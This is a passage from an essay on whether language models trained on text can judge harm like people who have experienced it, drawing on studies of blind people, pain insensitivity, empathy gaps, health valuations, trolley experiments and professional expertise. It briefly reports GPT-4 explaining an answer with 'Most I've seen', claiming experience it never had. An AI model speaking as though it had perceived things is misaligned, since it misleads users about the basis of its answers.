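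Another possible explanation is that people rarely mention what colour animals are. Kim and colleagues considered this but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued in a reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (2019), that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Language does convey other information about colour. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan note in *Learning about color from language* (2025) that many people blind from birth associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with hot and blue with cold.

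Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), added a language model to the comparison. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Some of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and others don't, such as an instruction manual. Sighted people's estimates correlated at an average of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted participants.

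GPT-4 and the blind participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, so text evidently contains much of this information. But the blind participants' answers were closer to those of the sighted participants than GPT-4's were, perhaps because they had handled such objects and talked to people about them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answer about the instruction manual, it began with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one and had presumably picked up the phrase from people who had.

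### Judging a pain one has never felt

Pain often matters morally, while colour rarely does. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, feel little of the pain that injuries normally cause. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared how these patients and people without the condition judge others' pain.

The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from the other group's. The patients were also about as ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of events that would cause pain, without seeing or hearing the victim react, they gave significantly lower ratings than the other group, varied more among themselves and felt less distress.

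The patients' ratings depended strongly on how empathetic they were, but the other group's did not. A 2009 brain-scanning study by Danziger's team may explain this. According to the British Psychological Society, when patients watched such clips, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions involved in taking other people's perspectives. The researchers thought these patients might be imagining the other person's point of view to make up for a bodily reaction they could not have.

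The patients had evidently learned which injuries hurt, and how much. They had more trouble recognising a painful event when nobody described it and the victim showed no reaction. A study that used only written descriptions would have missed this difficulty, because the patients did as well as everyone else on those. A model trained on text could similarly agree with doctors about written cases and still underestimate harm in a scene that nobody has described for it.

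The comparison probably makes the model look more capable than it is. People who cannot feel a burn may still have felt grief, fear and loneliness, and can draw on these when they think about someone else's pain. A model would have none of these experiences to draw on.

### What models know about the senses

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes similar tests of language models. The researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and flavours were. They gave the models written labels, such as the codes computers use for colours, and three sample ratings. They then compared the models' answers with judgments by people who had seen, heard or tasted the real thing.

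| What was compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Some of the lower figures can be partly explained by inconsistency among people. For consonants, the correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.46. The models also reproduced Western listeners' tendency to hear notes an octave apart as especially alike.

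The high correlations may overstate how much the models have learned about sensation. A model can rate two tones as similar just by comparing their frequencies or decibel levels. When GPT-4 explained its ratings of pitch, it referred to octaves and ratios, which it could have learned from books on music theory. The correlations were much lower for flavours and instruments, whose names contain no numbers to compare.

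Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's best on features that do not involve the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and hardly at all on features related to movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual features. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports a similar contrast and lists emotion among the things that models can learn from language alone.

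If that is right, text can teach a model that losing a leg is terrible more easily than it can teach what crossing a room is like afterwards. Knowing that the loss is terrible is enough for many moral judgments, but knowing what it is like to live with matters when someone has to decide whether a painful operation to save the leg is worth it.

These studies tested models that are now several generations old, but a gap also appears in newer ones. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts, whose meaning people are thought to anchor partly in bodily and emotional experience. When the models were asked to generate properties of each concept, their answers showed a large and consistent gap from people's. Other studies it cites found that models can approximate people's ratings of words for emotional and sensory qualities.

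The patients who could not feel pain showed a similar pattern. They did well when a description pointed out what mattered and worse when they had to find it themselves. The concept study did not test moral judgment, and a model that lists unusual properties of "justice" may still detect that a patient is confused. But the study gives a reason to doubt that a model's ratings of written cases show what it would detect without prompting.

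### Predicting everyday moral judgments

Models have become good at predicting what people think of ordinary behaviour. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call. On new situations, it gave the same answer as people about nine times in ten. Two years later, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that moral ratings from GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings across 464 short scenarios.

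A correlation this high can still hide disagreement. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model rates them as 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is 1 because the two sets of ratings rise in proportion, but the model and the people agree about only one act. In 2025 Matthew Grizzard and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier result. They found that ChatGPT ranked acts in nearly the same order as people did, but rated bad acts as worse and good acts as better.

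This kind of error matters most when someone must weigh one harm against another, like the doctor deciding whether to sedate a dying man. A model could rank every harm in the same order as the doctor but exaggerate how much worse one is than another, and so treat a close decision as obvious.

Delphi learned from explicit moral judgments, and companies train general-purpose models on human ratings, so these results don't show how much morality a model can learn from ordinary text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by looking inside 14 models. Seven had only been pretrained, and the other seven were versions of the same models after further training to follow instructions.

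The researchers used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short scenarios about each concern and recorded the numbers it computed internally. They compared the averages and found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each concern. They then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

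In all seven pretrained models, each of the five directions helped pick out the matching posts. Predicting text had therefore taught the models some moral distinctions before anyone rated their answers. Further training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. In one model, the researchers also found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

Some of the distinctions were faint, however. The researchers report only that each direction would rank a matching post above a non-matching one more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But artificially strengthening a direction shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire towards the corresponding concern in nearly every case.

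All of these studies compare models with the general public or with people who label posts, few of whom probably have much experience of serious harm. The studies show that text contains much of everyday morality. Whether it also contains what nurses and judges learn on the job depends partly on what they write down.

### What the written record leaves out

Wilma could learn about slavery from a novel because someone was free to write it. Most people who lived and died in slavery left no account of it, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to write. Slaveholders left ledgers and bills of sale, which list people with their prices. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, described a similar gap in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986). He wrote that survivors like him were not the true witnesses of the camps, because those who had experienced the worst had died or could not speak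 about it.

Some victims, such as newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, cannot write about what happened to them, so text contains only other people's descriptions. A neonatal nurse also has to interpret, since a baby cannot tell her where it hurts. But she can watch the baby's face, try something and see whether the crying stops.

Yu and colleagues note that training mostly on English text can also tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Most of the text about a famine may come from aid agencies and journalists, with very little from the people who went hungry.

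People who do write often have reasons to leave things out. Doctors keep conversations with dying patients confidential, and few publish their worst mistakes. A medical record may show that the family agreed to stop treatment, but not that the son agreed only because he was exhausted. Court opinions are also incomplete, since they give what the American judge Richard Posner called the "official story" of how judges decide.

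Other facts go unrecorded because everyone present takes them for granted, as people may with the colour of a polar bear. A doctor writing up a visit may not mention that the patient looked at his daughter before answering each question. The doctor could easily record this if she thought it mattered. A model could learn such facts if more people wrote them down.

Knowledge that nobody can put into words is harder to learn from text. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse before she can point to a sign of it.

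A model can learn some unstated knowledge from text, such as the rules of grammar, which it can infer from sentences that follow them, but it can't infer how a sick patient looks in the same way. If the nurse writes "doesn't look right" in the notes, a model can learn that she was worried and that patients with such notes often got worse, but it cannot learn from those words what she saw.

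## Do people who have undergone harm judge it differently?

If descriptions leave out something that matters, people who have undergone a harm should judge it differently from people who have only read about it. Psychologists have looked for this difference in judgments of pain, hardship, illness and online abuse. They have also compared written dilemmas with situations in which a person or an animal seems about to get hurt. They usually find a difference, but its direction varies, and in one case it disappeared within ten minutes.

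### Pain that has stopped

Legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is, and the people who apply them are seldom in pain at the time. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (*What Constitutes Torture?*, 2011) ran four experiments to test whether this affects people's judgments. They gave some participants a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes and asked them to judge the method. For solitary confinement, participants played a computer ball game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. For exposure to cold, they kept an arm in iced water while answering. People in pain were more likely to call a method torture, or unethical, than people who were comfortable.

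Another group put an arm in the iced water, took it out and answered ten minutes later. They judged the cold much as people who had never touched the iced water did. They had just found out how much it hurts and could have described it, so the difference came from feeling the pain while judging rather than from knowing about it.

The fourth experiment traced at least part of the gap to comfortable people underestimating the pain, so exaggeration by people in pain can't explain all of it. Still, holding an arm in iced water is far milder than torture, and these results can't show how quickly someone who had been tortured would lose insight into how bad the pain was. They also don't show how someone who had never felt cold would judge the pain, because all the participants, unlike people born unable to feel pain, had plenty of earlier experience to draw on.

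People remember what caused a feeling and roughly how strong it was, but they can't bring the feeling back at will, so they underestimate how strongly it influences behavior. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap.

### Having been through it

Most people would expect someone who has been through a divorce to be kinder to a colleague who is going through one. Research partly supports this. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) cites studies in which adults who had suffered from acne felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne, and people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to intervene if they saw child abuse. *Suffering and Compassion* (Lim and DeSteno, 2016) found that people who had lived through more severe adversity reported more empathy, which was associated with more compassion and more help for someone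 in need.

Ruttan and her co-authors suspected that this kindness has a limit. Someone who got through a hardship has forgotten how bad it felt but remembers that she coped, so she may have little patience with someone who doesn't. They tested this on people who had endured one of four hardships. In the table, compassion runs from 1 to 7 and competence from 0 to 100.

| What participants had endured | Whom they judged | Never endured it | Enduring it now | Endured it before |
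|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plunge into icy water | A man who backs out of the plunge | 4.60 (compassion) | – | 3.54 |
| An exhausting memory test | An employee who gives up halfway | 47 (competence) | 54 | 42 |
| Unemployment | A jobless man who starts selling drugs | 4.78 (compassion) | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Bullying | A bullied pupil who attacks other pupils | 5.43 (compassion) | – | 4.89 |
| Bullying | A bullied pupil who puts up with it | 5.68 (compassion) | – | 5.98 |

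People who had come through the hardship were the harshest judges of those who failed. Among the 54 people at the plunge, compassion differed by 0.65 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary). In the studies of the memory test (135 students), unemployment (227 people) and bullying (323 people), the differences were between 0.4 and 0.5, which psychologists consider small to moderate. People who had been bullied were, if anything, slightly kinder than others to the pupil who endured the bullying, though chance could explain that difference. Having been bullied made no difference when the pupil's violence came from grief over the death of a brother or sister, so the harshness was specific to the hardship the participants had known.

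People in the middle of the memory test had the same information as those who had taken it a week earlier, yet they were the most generous. This counts against the explanation that people who have been through something are less compassionate because they know it is bearable. The formerly unemployed thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other two groups did, and this partly accounted for their lack of compassion. As Ruttan and colleagues concede, they may know something that people still looking for work do not, since they know how their own unemployment ended.

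The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the memory-test and unemployment studies, the test compared people who had endured the hardship with the other two groups combined. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that chance could explain the difference between people who had endured the hardship and people with no experience of it. The plunge and bullying studies compared those two groups directly and found a difference, but their samples were modest. Only the plunge and memory-test studies used random assignment. People who have been unemployed, for example, may differ from people who never have in many ways besides having looked for work.

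Outsiders do not expect the effect. In a fifth study, 112 people read about the violent pupil and chose which of two teachers he should approach for a lighter punishment, and 99 of them chose the teacher who had overcome bullying.

### What an illness is worth

Ill people often rate their condition as less bad than healthy people imagine. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, while the public valued it at 0.39. In 1990 Norman Boyd and his colleagues reported a similar gap for colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen, with an average rating of 0.92 from people who had one and 0.80 from people who did not.

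The time trade-off is a common way to get such numbers. The researcher asks how many years of healthy life would be as good as ten years in the condition. An answer of eight years gives the condition a value of 0.8. Health services multiply these values by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments.

Suppose patients value a year in their condition at 0.8 of a healthy year, and people who have only read a description of it value it at 0.6. Ten years in that condition are then worth 8 healthy years by the patients' values and 6 by the readers'. A treatment that saves a patient's life but leaves her in that condition for ten years costs £140,000, and the health service will pay up to £20,000 for each healthy year. The service would fund the treatment if it used the patients' values, which put the cost at £17,500 per healthy year, but not if it used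 the readers' values, which put it at about £23,300.

The effect is reversed for a cure. Someone who would have lived ten years with the condition gains 2 healthy years from a cure by the patients' values and 4 by the readers'. If the cure costs £60,000, each healthy year costs £30,000 by the patients' values, which is too much, and £15,000 by the readers', which is not. Using the patients' higher values therefore strengthens the case for keeping people with the condition alive but weakens the case for curing them.

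*Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* (2019) reports that most national guidelines use the public's values for reasons of democratic legitimacy. Patients describe their health, and members of the public decide how much that state of health is worth.

The gap between patients and the public varies, and it does not always appear. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* (2019) compared about 200 Crohn's patients with 221 members of the public. For severe disease, the patients' average value was 0.73 and the public's was 0.65. For mild disease, the averages were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Thirty percent of the patients would not give up any time to be rid of severe disease, compared with 10 percent of the public. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) also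 found that survivors gave higher values than the public did, but it cites another study in which the public gave higher values than patients with bowel or breast cancer did.

A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference between how patients and the public rated health states, but a 2010 meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave higher ratings. The gap depends on the illness, its severity and how researchers ask the question.

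### Why patients and the public disagree

The best-known explanation is adaptation. People with a lasting illness learn new routines, find other things to enjoy and stop noticing much of what first upset them. Someone imagining the illness may picture the day of the diagnosis rather than an ordinary day three years later.

*Whom should we ask?* (2020), a review of the arguments, lists several ways patients can adapt, not all of which make them better judges. Patients may form a different and perhaps wiser idea of what health is. They may also become stoical and want only what they think they can still have, in which case a high rating might partly reflect the hopes they have given up. Multiple sclerosis might also make everyday annoyances seem trivial by comparison, a benefit that healthy people are unlikely to foresee.

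Other explanations attribute the error to the public. A written description of an illness lists what is wrong, so readers may focus on that and overlook the parts of life that would stay the same. If so, the description causes some of the disagreement, and a better one might reduce it. Patients and the public may also use the scale differently. For example, a patient who calls her health "good" may mean good for someone on dialysis.

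In 2005 Jason Riis and his colleagues avoided the last problem by giving handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people and asking them at random moments during a week what mood they were in. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, though the healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis. This suggests that patients do adapt. But people value more than mood. In the 1978 study, dialysis patients still rated their condition well below full health, so they would have given up years of life to be free of it.

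*Systematic review of health state utility values* (2016) includes a comparison of people living with a colostomy and people whose colostomy had been reversed. The second group valued life with a colostomy 0.20 lower, even though they had lived with one too, so the knowledge gained from experience does not by itself explain why current patients gave a higher value. The second group may have forgotten how well they coped, or the people who disliked the colostomy most may have been keenest to have it reversed.

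### Reading abuse after receiving it

People's own history affects how they judge online abuse, even though the abuse consists of words and a reader can see exactly what the target saw. In 2021 Deepak Kumar and his colleagues had 17,280 people rate more than 100,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had been harassed online were more likely to call a given comment toxic, as were young adults and LGBTQ+ people, who face more harassment than most.

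The survey does not show that harassment changed anyone's judgment, because a person with a broad idea of what counts as abuse will both flag more comments and remember more incidents as harassment. But a causal effect is plausible, because someone who has received a hundred messages about her address may recognise a threat in "nice house" that others miss.

Companies train models and content filters on human ratings like these. If one rater in five flags "nice house" and the company goes with the majority, the model learns that the comment is harmless. Kumar and his colleagues improved the accuracy of Perspective, a widely used filter, by 86 percent on average by adjusting it to individual raters. The disagreement was therefore predictable, and a filter that gives everyone the same answer can't reflect it.

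### Deciding with the victim in the room

Instead of comparing people with different pasts, researchers can also vary whether the harm is in front of the person judging it. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) did this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Students came into a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students did not know that no mouse would get a shock either way.

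Sixteen percent of the 192 students who faced the cages let the shock go to the five mice, while 34 percent of the 83 students who only read about the situation said they would. Students who faced the real cages were thus more willing to harm one mouse to spare five. Many psychologists would have predicted the opposite, since a leading theory holds that strong emotion makes people refuse to cause harm themselves.

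On average, the students thought there was a 55 percent chance that no shock would come, although only 12 were certain that none would. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable.

The students had also judged ten written dilemmas beforehand. Those more willing to sacrifice one to save several in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse case. In the real case, students' earlier answers did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and his co-authors concluded that written dilemmas reveal little about actual behaviour.

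Critics thought this went too far. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not show that the groups differ significantly. They tested for a significant difference and did not find one. In a reply with Arne Roets, Bostyn (2019) accepted the point and said that the experiment had too few participants to settle whether the groups differed. Plunkett and Greene combined the written answers differently and found a weak link with real behaviour. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that they had already run trolley problems with real stakes, such as how many donated meals children would get.

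A larger experiment has since used people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to choose between letting two people get a painful shock and giving it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. In his own account of the work, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the original claim that written answers have little predictive value now looks somewhat too strong.

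The participants watched the shocks happen and then chose again. About a third changed their choice, mostly to share the pain fairly. One explained that the single volunteer was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. These participants acted on details that written trolley problems usually leave out, such as what happened in a previous round and who is sitting with whom.

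Facing a real situation does not always make people more concerned for others, though. In a 2012 study that Bostyn and his co-authors cite, FeldmanHall and her colleagues found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imaginary.

### Virtual footbridges

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) describes a 2016 study in which Kathryn Francis and her colleagues gave 20 people a virtual reality version of the dilemma and another 20 a written version. In virtual reality, 70 percent pushed the man. Of those given the written version, 20 percent called pushing acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. When the study was repeated with 62 people, the figures were 63 percent in virtual reality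 and 10 percent for the written version.

Other experiments, some of them earlier, mostly found a difference in the same direction, but often a smaller one:

| Dilemma | Participants | Would harm one to save several: virtual reality | Written version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Diverting a trolley | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Pushing someone off a footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
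| Pushing someone off a footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

In driving dilemmas, where people chose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, the method of presentation made very little difference. The difference seems largest when people find it repugnant to imagine doing the act themselves.

Seeing the victims may make the five deaths harder to ignore. In the study with 107 people, those in virtual reality more often gave reasons about the people on the tracks, while readers more often talked about what the choice would mean for themselves. But in a second experiment from the study with 82 people, making the five deaths more vivid did not change participants' choices. Some people may also push because they know the man is a cartoon. The mouse experiment is less open to that objection and had a similar result.

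A later study of the footbridge dilemma, *Virtual morality in the helping professions* (Francis, Gummerum and colleagues, 2017), compared 20 university students with 20 trainee paramedics and 20 fire service incident commanders, who direct crews at the scene. The trained groups made the same judgments as the students on paper and the same choices in virtual reality, but they showed less emotional arousal and less regret after acting. Those who had been in the job longer scored lower on empathy and related traits.

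That result differs from that of an earlier study of written dilemmas, in which midwives and firefighters were less willing than other people to sacrifice one person for several. Francis and her colleagues tested only 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a small or moderate difference in choices. The groups also differed in age and sex as well as training. The paramedics were first-year students who spent most of the year at university, while the commanders were on average twice their age. Eighteen of the 20 commanders were men, compared with 3 of the 20 students. The commanders' lower arousal could come from years of attending accidents and fires, or people with lower arousal could be more likely to apply to the fire service.

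### How long the differences last

Current and past experience often have different effects. Someone in pain judges that pain to be worse than other people do, but only while it lasts. Someone living with an illness tends to judge it less bad than others do, especially if it is severe, and the colostomy comparison suggests that this can also wear off after recovery. Harshness towards people who give up appears once the hardship is over, and was present a week after the memory test and in adults who had once been bullied. People who have been harassed are also readier to see abuse in a comment, but nobody has shown how long this lasts. The trolley dilemmas show what people do with a victim in front of them, but not whether the encounter changes how they judge the next written case.

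This makes it unclear what it would mean for a text-trained model to judge harm as people who have undergone it do. A model that agreed with current dialysis patients would disagree with the public, and one that agreed with people who had overcome unemployment might give less compassionate judgments than one that agreed with people who had never lost a job. The model also learns mostly from accounts that people wrote after their pain had stopped, when they may already have been underestimating it. Doctors and judges have a similar problem, since they are rarely in pain when they make decisions about other people's pain.

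## Does professional practice improve moral judgment?

Many doctors and judges spend decades making decisions about harm to other people. Researchers who compare models with practitioners usually assume that this experience improves moral judgment. If it doesn't, a model that agrees with a panel of senior doctors has only matched the views of people who hold that job, and a model that disagrees with them may be no worse at moral judgment.

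### Learning to see what to do

Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry but never seem to have practical wisdom, by which he meant the ability to work out what is good for people and act on it. Geometry is abstract, so a clever young person can learn it quickly, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particular things, which takes years. In his example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light.

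Aristotle added that on subjects that rest on experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language". The young men he described had met few particular cases, whereas a text-trained model has probably read about more deathbeds than any doctor will attend. So although his description sounds like a language model, his argument counts against the model only if reading about a case teaches less than dealing with it.

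Aristotle did not think experience was enough for good moral judgment. A person of bad character aims at the wrong things, and experience may only make him cleverer at getting them. Aristotle also thought that pleasure and pain can corrupt judgments about what to do, though not judgments about triangles. Still, he advised people to heed the unproved opinions of their experienced elders as much as proofs, because experience "has given them an eye".

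In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe how ethical expertise might develop in five stages. They took these stages from skills such as driving and chess.

| Stage | What a driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed, following a rule |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine, and changes up when it races |
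| Competent | Chooses a goal, such as leaving the motorway safely, and works out how to reach it |
| Proficient | Senses that the car is going too fast for the bend, then decides what to do |
| Expert | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without thinking about it |

The brothers suggest that people learn ethics in the same way. A child learns never to lie. Then a killer asks where her friend is hiding, she tells the truth, and the friend dies. Her regret teaches her to make an exception when the truth would get someone seriously hurt. That rule will eventually fail her as well, and after enough such experiences she will know when to lie without consulting any rule. To show how little an expert needs to reason, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers, at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. In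 a later version of the theory, Rousse and Dreyfus add a sixth stage, mastery, and say that experts do sometimes deliberate, but differently from the way beginners calculate.

On this account, people learn by caring how things turn out, so a driver who enjoys skidding will not improve. Skidding and losing at chess are plainly failures, but it is much less clear what counts as failure in ethics. The brothers answer that expert conduct is whatever those already accepted as ethical experts do and approve of. They admit that this is circular but think it is not viciously so. The circularity seems more damaging than they allow, because a trainee on a ward where senior staff routinely ignore patients' wishes could pass through all five stages and become an expert at ignoring them.

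### When intuition deserves trust

Chess and driving may also be unusually easy to learn from. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about professional intuition, since Klein had spent much of his career admiring experts and Kahneman had spent much of his documenting their errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they explain that they mostly agreed about when to trust intuition.

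Some of the best evidence for intuition comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how. Interviewers went through particular incidents with them and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used them in a teaching programme for new nurses. Much of what the nurses had learned from practice could therefore be put into words, but only after interviewers asked them about specific cases.

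The nurses' intuition was good because sick babies show reliable signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires regularities in the environment and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under particular conditions.

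Practice can make people more confident without making their judgment more accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he remained just as confident. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

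Moral decisions meet these conditions only in part. The doctor who has to choose between relieving a dying man's pain and keeping him awake to say goodbye to his children soon finds out whether the sedative worked, so she can become very good at choosing doses. But she gets no such feedback on whether the relief was worth the lost farewell. The man cannot tell her, his children may never talk to her about it, and she doesn't see what would have happened if she had waited.

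Some moral decisions also resemble the typhoid case. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. When doctors withdraw life support because they think a brain injury is hopeless, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm that they were right.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed professions where experience brings real skill and professions where it doesn't. He put livestock judges and test pilots in the first group, and court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists in the second. Nurses and physicians were in both because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is normal, and warn that professionals have trouble telling where their own skill ends. A doctor who is right about doses every day could easily come to feel just as reliable when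 judging how much a chance to say goodbye matters.

### After something goes wrong

If people learn from regret, they should make better decisions just after a bad outcome than they did before it. Childbirth is a good test because the doctor has only two options, vaginal delivery or caesarean section. In a 2021 study described by UMass Amherst, the university's health economist Manasvini Singh examined 21 years of records from two hospitals, covering 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors.

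After a vaginal delivery with complications, a doctor was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to deliver the next patient by caesarean, depending on the statistical model. After a complicated caesarean, the doctor was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next patient vaginally. One patient's complications are not a medical reason to change how the next patient delivers.

Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that switching after a failure is sensible when consecutive cases are closely alike, which births generally are not. Only the most recent delivery had an effect, and the effect disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. A doctor who was really learning from complications would presumably also consider the delivery before last and remember the lesson for more than three days. More experienced doctors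 followed the rule more often, and switching was associated with slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies. However, the rule changed at most two or three births in a hundred, and most decisions were unaffected.

Another study concerns warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) identified 530 Ontario doctors who each had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a major bleed. They compared how these doctors treated similar patients in the 90 days before and after the admission. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21 percent lower afterwards. For a doctor who had been prescribing it to 50 patients in 100, that would mean a fall to about 44. Prescriptions for an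 unrelated heart drug did not change.

Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in doctors' prescribing after a patient who was not on warfarin had a stroke that the drug might have prevented, although such a stroke ought to make doctors more willing to prescribe it. Doctors may feel that they caused a bleed but that the disease caused a stroke. Some philosophers would defend a moral difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. But the next patient presumably wants whichever treatment is less likely to leave her dead or disabled, and one earlier patient's bleed is very little evidence of which treatment that is.

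The evidence is not conclusive. The estimate for bleeds only just reached statistical significance, and the lack of a significant change after strokes does not prove that the two experiences have different effects. Unlike the effect in the delivery room, this one did not fade quickly. The fall was larger among patients whom the doctors treated when more time had passed since the bleed.

### Moral reasoning in medical school

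Most students' moral reasoning improves at university, according to the standard tests, but medical students' often does not. Hren, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, gave one of these tests to 707 students across all six years of medical school in Zagreb. The test presents five dilemmas and asks how important various considerations are in each. People score highly if they favour moral ideals over existing rules or the interests of the people involved. Third-year students scored highest, and scores were lower from the fourth year, when all the courses involve patients.

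Hren and colleagues conclude that clinical teaching directly caused the decline, but their own data give reason to doubt this. The 75 students they tested in both their second and fourth years averaged 34.7 the first time and 34.8 the second. Students who started high tended to fall and those who started low tended to rise, as one would expect if scores vary a little by luck. The retests took place in the autumn, when the fourth-year students had barely begun their clinical courses, so the results don't rule out a later decline. However, the evidence for such a decline comes from comparing different people. Murrell (2014), in *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*, compared 165 students in different years and found no significant differences.

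A lower score on this test may not mean that a student's moral judgment has got worse. The test is based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who put reasoning from universal principles at the top of his scale, while the Dreyfus brothers put reliance on principles near the bottom of theirs. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a student who stops citing ideals and pays more attention to the patient's family and the customs of the ward might be making progress. In *Moral judgement development during medical student clinical training*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) interviewed 35 Australian students, who described coming to identify with their seniors and understanding the clinical context better. The test can't distinguish whether such changes reflect wisdom or conformity.

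Results from another measure, the Moral Competence Test, are harder to explain away. People taking the test rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma, and they score high if they judge the arguments by their quality even when they disagree with the conclusion. In *Exploring moral competence regression* (2024), first-year medical students averaged 29.4 points and final-year students 21.9. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* (2025) reports that the two groups began at a similar level, but by the final year the psychology students scored higher and the medical students lower. *Moral competency of students at a german medical school* (2024) found only a small drop over one year, from 32.5 to 30.4. Students who had never worked in health care scored 3 points higher than those who had.

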